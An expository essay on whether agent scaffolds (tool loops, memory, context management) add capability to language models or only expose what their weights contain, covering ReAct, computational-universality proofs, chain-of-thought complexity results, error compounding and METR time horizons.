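# Whether agent scaffolds add new capability or only expose what the weights already contain

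## What a scaffold is and what the dispute is about

An agent scaffold is the software around a large language model that lets the model work through a task in many steps. The scaffold writes the model's instructions, runs programs the model requests, keeps notes, and calls the model again until the work ends or reaches a limit. The model is only the trained network, and its weights are the fixed numbers that define it. An agent is a model and a scaffold that together take a sequence of actions toward a goal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two scaffolds for programming.

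Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's ability comes from this software. Some think a scaffold creates abilities that the model did not have. Others think it only lets the model use abilities that training had already put into the weights, and that the agent fails wherever those abilities fall short. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "contain", which the two sides use differently.

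### What a model does in one call

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. Simon Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how this works. Software converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that each refer to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The input and output together must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

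Using a model in this way does not change its weights, so the next call has no information from earlier calls unless its input includes it. Willison explains that a chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software keeps the transcript and resends all of it with every new message.

A model also can't look anything up or run a program. It can only write a request. In Willison's example, the prompt includes a formula that the model can write to get the weather in a city. The model writes the formula with "San Francisco" in it and stops. Ordinary code finds the formula in the output, runs the matching function, and calls the model again with a longer prompt that includes the temperature. The request is known as a tool call, and the function is known as a tool. The model used its weights to recognize that the question needed a weather lookup, but the temperature in the final answer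 came from outside them.

### The parts of a scaffold

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared the scores of 18 models under different scaffolds, list a scaffold's usual parts: tools, management of the context window, memory, prompts, documents with instructions for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, voting among several answers, and steps in which a model criticises its own work. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, code that alters the model's internals, for instance by further training, does not usually count as scaffolding. Usage of the term varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and context that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, which suits this dispute better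 because everything they cover lies outside the weights.

A scaffold's memory can be as simple as a text file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of a notes file into the context window at the start of each session, and that text is the model's only record of earlier sessions. When the window fills up, the scaffold compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early on. A scaffold can also give part of the job to a subagent, which consists of one or more further model calls with a separate context window and returns only its result. *Beyond the Model* (2026), on agents for software engineering, notes that this can help divide up a task but adds coordination overhead. Stopping rules cap the number of steps or the money spent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that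 without them, a loop can run indefinitely or spawn subagents until the budget is gone.

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, works out which of these parts are essential by removing them one at a time. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, so it is "a generator, not an agent". Without tools, the model can't see or change anything outside its context window. Without context management, old output piles up until the useful parts get lost. The fourth condition is a control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a test or a hard limit. Without one, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, the model does all the reasoning and the scaffold acts on its outputs without reviewing them. The case that a scaffold adds capability is weaker if it only carries out the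 model's requests than if it also catches mistakes.

### A failing test, with and without a loop

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether other programs behave as they should. Anthropic's developer documentation walks through an example request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

Suppose first that a bare model receives this request in a single call. It has not seen the file and cannot open it, so it can ask for the code or guess at mistakes common in such files. If the user pastes in the code and the error messages, a capable model may well write a correct repair, but the user has to copy it into the file, run the tests, and return with any new errors. The user is then supplying by hand the tools, memory and loop that a scaffold would provide.

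With a scaffold, Anthropic's example takes four turns.

| Turn | What the model wrote | What the scaffold did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the tests | Ran them and added the output, three failures, to the context |
| 2 | Requests to read the program file and the test file | Fetched both and added their contents |
| 3 | An edit to the program file and a request to run the tests again | Changed the file, ran the tests and added the result: all three pass |
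| 4 | A sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call | Ended the loop and returned the sentence to the user |

The model made the diagnosis. The scaffold contained no information about what was wrong with the file, and the same code would run for any other request. But the model could not have known which tests were failing until the scaffold ran them, and the report of success is credible because it is based on a test program's output. The stopping rule also mattered. Anthropic notes that a two-turn cap would have ended the run before the edit. The same weights would then have failed at a task they were able to do.

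This pattern of acting, observing and acting again goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In its formulation, the context cₜ is the record of all observations and actions up to step t, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. *ReAct* added the set of all language L to the set of actions A, so that the model could also write a "thought". A thought âₜ does not affect the outside world or return an observation. It only extends the context for the next step to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). In the question-answering experiments, the real actions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer.

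Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt of their main model, Google's PaLM-540B, without changing its weights. On a fact-checking benchmark, the loop scored higher than the same model reasoning step by step without Wikipedia (60.9% against 56.3%), but it scored slightly lower on questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%). Among the prompting methods, switching between the loop and a majority vote over the model's unaided answers scored highest on both benchmarks.

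The way the runs failed is more telling than the scores. Yao and colleagues read a sample of runs on the multi-passage questions and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without Wikipedia and none with it. Access to Wikipedia removed that weakness but not the model's other reasoning errors, which rose from 16% of failures to 47%. This category includes runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The loop's value also depended on the model's weights. Smaller versions of PaLM did worse with the loop than with any of the other three prompting methods, until further training on 3,000 successful runs made it their best method.

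*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raises a complication about a household text game in the same experiments. The worked examples in the prompt came from the same class of problem as the task, and the thoughts in them steered the model toward success. Some of the skill the model showed may therefore have come from the people who wrote the examples.

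### The two views at their strongest

People who think scaffolds add capability can argue from an example. Suppose a developer tests a model by asking it questions and finds the answers harmless. Someone else then puts the model in a loop with a command line, a memory and a goal. The resulting system tries something, reads the error message, tries again, and resumes the next day where it left off. Nobody tested for this, and the network alone could not have done it, because it keeps no record of previous attempts and cannot run commands. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, argues on such grounds that the scaffold is not an "optional engineering wrapper". Gundlach and colleagues add that the same scaffold helps some models and hinders others, so testing a model alone does not predict what it will do with a scaffold. In the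 most extreme cases they found, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, although their baseline was one particular general-purpose scaffold and a different baseline would have given different figures.

The reply is that a loop around a model that cannot debug just keeps producing bad repairs. The core of *mini-swe-agent*, a deliberately minimal scaffold, is about 100 lines of code, and its makers report scores above 74% with it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. SWE-bench uses this bare loop to compare models without differences between scaffolds affecting the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a general reason for this view, which is that every part of a scaffold ultimately serves to give the model the right context at each step. If so, the intelligence in the next step comes from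 the weights. History also supports this view. According to AISafety.info, some people expected scaffolding to improve models rapidly, perhaps as far as artificial general intelligence, and this did not happen.

The figure of 100 lines is a little misleading, though, because those lines give the model a command line, through which it can use any other program it is allowed to run on the machine. The argument about context is similarly incomplete. A scaffold can add test results or search results to the context that no amount of computation on the weights would have produced, and a tool call can change a file as well as report on it.

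### Three meanings of "contain"

Take a bug that a certain model repairs in one attempt out of twenty. Do its weights contain the ability to fix it?

If "contain" means computable in principle, the weights contain the repair, because some prompt and scaffold would produce it given unlimited time and memory. This is a very weak condition. Universality theorems suggest that even modest models can meet it for any computation, given a suitable loop and external memory. In this sense a scaffold hardly ever adds anything, but only because a long enough prompt could spell out the whole method, in which case the skill is the prompt writer's.

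A more useful meaning is elicitable capability, which is what a model achieves with the best scaffold and prompting that people can feasibly find. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a correct repair, sixty attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If sixty attempts are feasible and a test reliably recognises a correct repair, the ability is elicitable, and an evaluator who tried once and recorded a failure has underestimated the model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what people could have got out of the model. AISafety.info says safety tests need scaffolds because prompts alone do not easily bring out a model's latent abilities.

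Someone who relies on the system will care about dependable capability, meaning what a given model and scaffold achieve at a stated success rate and cost. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, sixty attempts with a test succeed about 95% of the time, at up to sixty times the price. In this sense the scaffold adds capability, although the weights are the same and no single attempt is any better.

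So one person can say that the scaffold only revealed what was there, another can say that it made a useless system useful, and both can be right about the same bug. People who play down scaffolds tend to mean elicitable capability, and sometimes slide into meaning what is computable in principle, a sense in which their claim cannot be wrong. People who stress scaffolds usually mean dependable capability. Gundlach and colleagues in effect separate elicitable from dependable capability in their advice to leaderboard designers. They recommend testing models in the scaffold people will actually use if the goal is to learn how they will perform in ordinary use, and taking the best result from several scaffolds if the goal is to learn the most a system can do.

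Agreeing on what the word means leaves two questions open. The first is how large the elicitation gap is for current models and whether it is closing. The second is how to credit outside parts, since the test in this example did work that the model could not do for itself.

### Skill and agency

The discussion so far has been about skill, which is how well a system does a task. Agency, a separate property, is whether a system acts toward a goal and how far it gets before a person has to choose the next step. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that doesn't require them to be good at it. PaLM showed agency with very little skill in the runs where it repeated itself, while a bare model that writes a correct repair and then stops has the skill but almost no agency.

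A scaffold can change a model's agency without changing its skill. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before every file edit and every command. In its automatic mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The weights and the skill at repairing login code can be the same in both modes, but more happens between human decisions in automatic mode. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes loops by what triggers them and what stops them. In the simplest kind, a user's prompt starts each round. A programmer who replaced the user with a timer would have a system that works unattended but has no new skill.

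The weights contribute to a system's agency as well as its skill. In the auth.ts example, the loop ended because the model wrote a reply without a tool call, and the loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also runs until the model delivers a result instead of acting. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights, which therefore supply some of the tendency to keep going.

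A scaffold can make a model more dangerous without adding any skill, so evidence that scaffolds add no skill is not evidence that they are safe. If a model can find security flaws when someone asks, a scaffold that has it search for them continuously is a new hazard, even if it finds no flaw that the model would have missed on its own.

### Why the answer matters for rules

A model-level rule applies because of a model's own properties, such as its test scores, while a system-level rule applies because of how someone wraps, connects and uses the model. If the weights determine what any agent built on them can do, regulators can test a model thoroughly with good scaffolds before its release and need not regulate the products later built on it. If scaffolds add dangerous abilities or agency, such a test covers only the systems that existed when it was run.

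Restricting a model to use as a tool model, one that people may use only to answer requests, is hard in practice. Willison says a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code, so anyone with access to the model can turn it into an agent in an afternoon, whatever the licence allows. The elicitable meaning of "contain" is also a problem for model-level rules, because the weights may have contained an ability at release even though nobody had yet found the scaffold that brings it out. The developer's tests would then have missed the ability even though they were honest, and a rule that covers only the model before release makes nobody responsible for testing it again.

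## How memory and a loop let a fixed model run any algorithm

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an existing language model with added memory can in principle compute anything a computer can. Two later papers strengthened the result, and the more recent one extends it to untrained networks. The constructions are simple enough to follow step by step, and they show that the weights do little of the computation.

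### Why a model alone is a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol and the current state together determine the next state.

A language model is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, which software can arrange by always choosing the most probable next token. With a bounded context window, such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine whose state is the text in the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, the number of possible states has more than 19,000 digits, but it is still finite. If each new token depends only on the 4,096 before it, generating for longer only moves the system from one of these states to another.

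No fixed number of states is enough for some tasks, such as checking whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. An automaton with 1,000 states cannot do this for rows of every length. Among the rows of 1 to 1,001 opening brackets, at least two must leave it in the same state. If each of those two rows is then followed by the right number of closing brackets for one of them, the automaton gives the same verdict for both and is wrong about one.

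A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can do it. It also has a finite set of states Q and a finite set of symbols Σ, but it adds a tape of unlimited length and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Its rules form a function f: Q × Σ → Σ × {−1, +1} × Q. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, f determines the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. The machine can check the brackets by going back and forth along the tape, crossing off one of each kind until none remain.

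A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any algorithm. A system that can imitate a single universal machine can therefore run any algorithm, a property called computational universality.

No physical computer has an endless tape, so a laptop is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton too. People still call it a general-purpose computer because the same processor can handle bigger jobs if someone adds memory. Schuurmans asked whether a language model could serve as this kind of processor without any change to its weights.

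### The model as a processor

The model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. Schuurmans connected it to a memory called a dictionary, a list of names with a value for each. Numbered entries hold the tape, so "42" contains the symbol in cell 42. The entry "i" contains the position of the head. The entry "op" contains the text of the next prompt, much as the instruction register of an ordinary processor holds the instruction the processor is about to carry out.

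In each cycle, outside code takes the text in "op", fills in any stored values that the text refers to, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The code then searches the model's reply for assignments of the form name = "value" and for requests to raise or lower a number, and applies them to the dictionary. One of these assignments normally puts a new prompt into "op", and the cycle repeats until "op" contains "halt".

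If the outside code could be any program, it could do the computing itself, and readers would learn nothing about the model from the proof. Schuurmans therefore limited the code to work that a finite automaton can do, mostly finding and replacing text that matches simple patterns. He allowed references to nest only two deep, because unlimited nesting would have made the code more powerful than a finite automaton. So the model and the code around it are both finite automata, and only the dictionary has no size limit.

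Schuurmans chose to imitate U(15,2), a universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It is one of the smallest known, with 15 states (A to O) and two symbols (0 and 1). What he calls a prompt program has one instruction text for each state. Each text contains the action for reading a 0, a condition that substitutes another action if the symbol is 1, and a request for the result. Every prompt starts with the same preface of worked examples showing how the assignments and conditions work.

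### One cycle in full

The rule for state A reading 0 is f(A, 0) = (0, +1, B), which means write 0, move right and go to state B. Suppose the head is at cell 42, which contains a 0.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside code | Takes the instruction text for state A from "op" and adds the preface |
| 2 | Outside code | Looks up "i" and finds 42, looks up "42" and finds 0, and puts 0 into the condition, which now reads "if 0==1" |
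| 3 | Model | Receives the prompt and replies `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1` |
| 4 | Outside code | Replaces `%[B]` with the instruction text for state B and `%[i]` with 42 |
| 5 | Outside code | Stores B's text in "op", stores 0 in entry "42", and raises "i" to 43 |

At the end of the cycle, the dictionary matches the Turing machine. The symbol has been written, the head is one cell further right, and the next prompt is the one for state B.

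The model performed only step 3. It had to determine that 0 does not equal 1, so the condition fails and the first action stands, and then copy out that action. Its input did not include the tape, the number 42, or any indication of what the machine was computing.

This narrowness makes a proof possible. The prompt depends only on the state and the symbol under the head, so the model can encounter only a small number of different prompts. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but the machine does the same thing in state F whichever symbol it reads, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29, choosing the most probable token every time, and printed the outputs, which were all correct. If the dictionary matches the Turing machine at the start of a cycle and the model answers correctly, the two also match at the end. The 29 correct outputs therefore support the claim that they match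 after any number of cycles.

### The caveats in the 2023 paper

Schuurmans reports that the 29 answers were hard to get. He did not succeed with every model he tried, and he describes the behaviour of the one that worked as brittle. The prompts had to be so terse that they were unpleasant to read. His biggest difficulty was with conditions, because he could not get the model to handle if-then-else reliably. Each instruction therefore sets a default action and then uses a plain if-then to override it. Another universal machine, with six states and four symbols, needs three conditions for each state, and he could not make that work without adding states, which made the construction much clumsier.

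The model had 540 billion parameters and was universal in the formal sense, yet it struggled with if-then-else, a basic programming construct. Schuurmans expected better models to have less trouble, which is plausible. But the episode shows that a model may be able to run any algorithm in principle and still be unreliable at simple steps.

Earlier researchers had also proved that neural networks can be computationally universal, but they usually chose the weights for that purpose and assumed unlimited numerical precision. Schuurmans used an existing model without changing its weights, so his result bears directly on what a scaffold can do with frozen weights from the outside.

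### Doing without the parser

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) saw a weakness in the earlier proof because the code that searched and edited the text did some of the computation. They wanted a proof in which the model did all of it by producing text.

A Lag system, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang described in 1963, consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the rules just copy the first symbol to the end, "abc" becomes "bca" and then "cab", so the string behaves like a ring that turns one place per step. A language model works the same way when it takes text from the front of a long string and adds its output at the back.

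Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system looking at two symbols at a time can imitate any Turing machine. For U(15,2), they needed 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. They gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every call) containing copies of the full list of rules. They then checked that the model applied every rule correctly, again with deterministic decoding.

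The proof still needs two changes to the way a model normally generates text. First, when a text outgrows the context window, the model is usually assumed to condition on the most recent tokens. In the proof, the window has to start at the beginning of the string and move along it while the output goes to the far end, even though the model learned to predict the token right after its window. Second, the model must be able to produce two symbols in one step, which 16 of the 2,027 rules require. If every step deletes one symbol and adds one, the string can never grow, and the system is only a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that cannot leave the stretch of tape its input occupies. Such machines can run many algorithms, but they are not universal.

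The paper describes the model as "unaided", but some program has to store the string, cut out the next two symbols, put the system prompt in front of them, call the model and attach the reply to the end of the string. That program is a scaffold, though the 2024 proof shows that it can be almost trivial and contain no part of the algorithm.

Removing the dictionary also makes the system much slower, although it can still compute exactly the same things. Each rule rewrites a symbol based on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information travels only leftward along the string. Moving the head left on a string of n symbols takes 2n steps. Moving it right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, because a marker has to go round the ring the long way while a second, slower marker keeps track of where it should stop. For a string of 1,000 symbols, moving one cell to the right takes about 998 million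 calls to the model, or more than 31 years at one call per second. The 2023 system did it in a single call, because its dictionary gave direct access to any cell.

### Universality without training

The 2024 paper ended with a conjecture, described there as extreme, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*.

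The team first redid the proof for a trained model. Google had withdrawn the Gemini version they had used most recently, so nobody else could check the result. The new proof uses Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public, and a smaller Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback.

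Lewandowski and colleagues needed another method for random weights because an untrained network cannot follow a system prompt. They set a network's weights at random, froze them, and trained two small additional networks, an encoder that gives each symbol of the Lag system a numerical code and a decoder that turns codes back into symbols. Training adjusted the codes so that the frozen network, given the codes for any two symbols, would produce the code for the output required by the matching rule. They tried this on three kinds of network, including one built on attention, the central mechanism of current language models, and one with the older recurrent design. They used 30 random initialisations. The search could fail below a certain size, which differed between designs. Once the codes had 64 dimensions, every run found a set that satisfied all 1,857 rules.

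This method partly moves the training into the search for symbol codes instead of eliminating it. The search can adjust about 16,000 values, since there are 250 codes (one for each symbol and one to mark the end of an output) with 64 numbers each. The frozen network still has to combine the symbols, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time, so it cannot apply a rule about a pair. A random network mixes its inputs in a fixed and complicated way, and the search looks for codes that make that mixing agree with the rules. With so many values to adjust, it is less surprising than it first sounds that such codes exist.

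Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's programmability, which is how easily someone can find a prompt that makes the model carry out the computation they want. In their view, the model's expressiveness, meaning the range of computations it can carry out, does not come from training. A trained model accepts a description in English, while an untrained one needs a specially constructed code. They think later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers, also improve programmability by moving some of the search for a good prompt from the user to the model.

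### What the proofs leave out

In all of these constructions, a person supplies the algorithm. To make U(15,2) multiply two numbers, someone has to write out a method for multiplication, translate it into the machine's encoding and put it on the tape. The model only applies the rules. In the 2023 system, a 29-row table could replace Flan-U-PaLM, and the machine would work just as well and run much faster. Schuurmans and colleagues prove a similar result. A 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the previous three using only a table, can imitate any Turing machine under the same kind of decoding, so a model's ability to do this doesn't suggest that it has hidden talents.

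The proofs also put no limit on how long a computation may take, so the 31-year step is valid. They require every call to be correct, because one wrong symbol can corrupt the rest of the computation and nothing in the constructions detects or repairs it. Real agents make mistakes, and their chance of finishing falls as the number of steps grows, so a theorem about error-free execution cannot predict how they will perform.

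For the same reasons, universality cannot measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose someone has a program that finds security flaws in software. With enough patience, they could encode it for a random network to run, but the network would add nothing to what they could already do, because the same program would finish sooner on a laptop. Since random networks can also be universal, universality does not help developers or regulators tell which models are dangerous.

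Lewandowski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than this allows. They argue that because language models are universal, the failures other researchers have reported in planning and mathematical reasoning do not come from inherent computational limits, and can in principle be blamed on the prompt. This is true if "can plan" means that the plan is computable in principle, but the prompt that repairs the failure may then have to contain an entire planning algorithm. Researchers who say that a model cannot plan usually mean that it does not plan when asked in ordinary language, and universality does not refute that claim.

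The idea of programmability is more useful than the theorem that led to it. If a person can get a working repair by writing "fix the failing tests", the knowledge of how to debug must be in the weights, since it is not in the prompt. An untrained network would need a prompt or a code that spelled out everything about debugging. So even if "training only improves programmability", the weights contribute a lot, because that improvement includes all the knowledge a user no longer has to supply. Programmability also helps define elicitable capability, which is roughly what people can get a model to do in a limited amount of time. This definition is informal, since how easy it is to find a prompt depends on who is looking and what they already know.

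### A limit that a loop does lift

So far this supports people who play down scaffolds. They may say that the loop only let the model execute somebody else's algorithm. A reply comes from work on much smaller amounts of computation than universality requires.

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer input does not give it more layers. Some problems seem to need steps that follow one another. One example is finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a list of swaps. The obvious method is to track the ball through each swap in order. If the list is long enough, a network with a fixed number of layers has too few to do this. It would need a shortcut that avoids going through the list swap by swap, and under standard conjectures no such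 shortcut works for all lists.

A model can solve this by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each position it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can follow more swaps than its layers could track alone. Writing out intermediate steps before an answer is called chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much computational power this adds depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

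| Intermediate steps | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve | Cannot follow the ball through a list of any length |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n | No known problem for which this many steps help |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, and at most what memory proportional to n allows | Following the ball |
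| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

Matching a finite automaton is an achievement here but was a limitation earlier, because the two results rest on different idealised assumptions. Schuurmans keeps the window at a fixed size and considers inputs too long to fit in it. Merrill and Sabharwal let the window grow with the input and ask what the network can do before it has written anything.

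The general result is that TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n). Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps on an input of length n, CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and SPACE(s) is the set that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of tape. The first half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The text serves as the tape, and the proof gives the transformer a way to look back through the text for the entry it needs. For example, checking whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another takes a number of tokens that grows with the square of n.

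This is a better argument for the loop than universality is. The same kind of network, given the same input, can solve whole new classes of problems when it can write and reread its own text, without an outside memory or a parser. Similarly, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that chain of thought lets transformers with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers, even with finite numerical precision.

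The negative results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. They rule out only solutions that work for inputs of every length, so a large model may still handle every list of swaps it is given in practice. The positive results assume a slightly idealised network and show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

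A model that reasons at length before answering already uses chain of thought within a single call. The software that generates its tokens one at a time supplies all the repetition these theorems require, so a user who just asks questions gets the benefit without a scaffold. A scaffold adds to this when the work outgrows the context window.

### When the working outgrows the window

Chain of thought takes up more of the context window with every step, so a computation of T steps needs a context of about T tokens, even if most of the early steps no longer matter. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a small piece of scaffolding called PENCIL to deal with this. When the model finishes part of a computation, it writes a marker, and outside code deletes the intermediate steps for that part and keeps only the result. In a multiplication,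 the steps of each addition are deleted once the sum is known. The context then grows with the memory the computation needs, which is often far less than the number of steps. PENCIL deletes only text that no later step will use, as guaranteed by the rules of the programming language, unlike compaction in a coding agent.

Xu and colleagues tested whether training could produce the kind of processor that earlier proofs had only shown to be possible. They designed MicroPy, a minimal programming language that can express any computation, and trained a transformer to execute its programs one small step at a time. The transformer had 59.5 million parameters, about one nine-thousandth as many as Flan-U-PaLM. The training programs were random and meaningless, with at most 128 steps each. Some came from a generator that targeted rare situations, so that the training data covered every type of step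 the language allows.

They tested it on human-written programs that copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked or solved small logic puzzles. The longest run had 7,552 steps, about 60 times the limit in training. Every token was correct across 252 programs and roughly 225,000 steps. No step needed more than about 2,200 tokens of context, within the 4,096-token window. Without the deletions, some runs would have overflowed the window before they finished.

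The ability in this experiment can be traced fairly precisely to three sources, none of which would have been enough alone. Training put the rules of MicroPy into the weights, whereas in the earlier constructions a prompt or a code had to supply them. The scaffold kept the context short enough for the longer runs to fit. The people who wrote the test programs supplied the algorithms for multiplication and the logic puzzles.

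Xu and colleagues' evidence comes from only one training run, with one random seed and data from one generator. The numbers had at most ten bits and the puzzles at most four variables. The network cannot run a program that needs more than 4,096 tokens of live information at once, and its perfect accuracy on these tests does not prove that it would stay correct at every length.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for keeping each call short. A transformer with finite precision that has to process inputs of unlimited length by itself cannot simulate some Turing machines because of rounding errors. Under certain assumptions, it fails on some machines even with infinite precision, because changing one part of the input affects the output less as the input grows. An agent with separate modules for deciding, executing and remembering can simulate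 any Turing machine, even when its transformer has finite precision.

I think this result is compatible with the claim that universality is intrinsic to language model decoding, though the two seem to contradict each other. Lewandowski and colleagues give the network only two symbols at a time, preceded by at most a fixed prompt, and keep the rest of the string outside the context window, so the network never processes a long input.

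## Why errors compound over long tasks and when a scaffold can stop it

The universality proofs don't account for errors, but people usually put a model in a loop for long tasks, where errors can accumulate. A scaffold's value therefore depends a good deal on how fast errors accumulate and whether anything outside the model can stop them.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a task has n steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p. If a single wrong step spoils the result, the model's chance of completing the task is pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

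The longest task the model can do at a success rate s has length n = ln s / ln p, which comes from solving pⁿ = s for n.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the 50% length ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why progress can look slow on tests of single questions while agents improve quickly. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on such a test, but it increases the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. A small change in the weights can therefore let an agent complete much longer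 tasks in the same scaffold.

A scaffold can also raise the chance of getting each step right. Suppose a test or other check catches a share r of the wrong steps, and the model then repairs them. The chance that a step ends up right rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 0.999, which again raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. On this arithmetic, a check that catches nine mistakes in ten increases the 50% length as much as a new model with a tenth of the error rate would.

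### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that language models are a dead end. On a slide from March 2024, he lets e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers (LeCun, 2024). An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the trade publication PPC Land, he was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

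LeCun applies the argument to tokens rather than agent steps, which makes his version much more pessimistic. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Models that reason before they answer often write that much and still get the answer right. Either ruinous tokens are far rarer than that, or a wrong token usually doesn't ruin the answer, and probably both are true. Many words in an answer could be different without changing the result, and a model can write a false line and correct it in the next one.

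According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford site, the algebra behind exponential error compounding is correct, and the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. For agents, the answer depends on the task. A bad edit to a program shows up as a failing test, so the model can try again. But if an agent sends a customer the wrong invoice, no later step can undo that.

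### Half-lives and time horizons

The most widely used measurements of how agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives an agent tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to the logarithm of that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent takes. The original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

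Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that one number could describe how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In his model, an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so the result doesn't depend on how the task is divided. Under this model, an agent that can complete a day's work half the time has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

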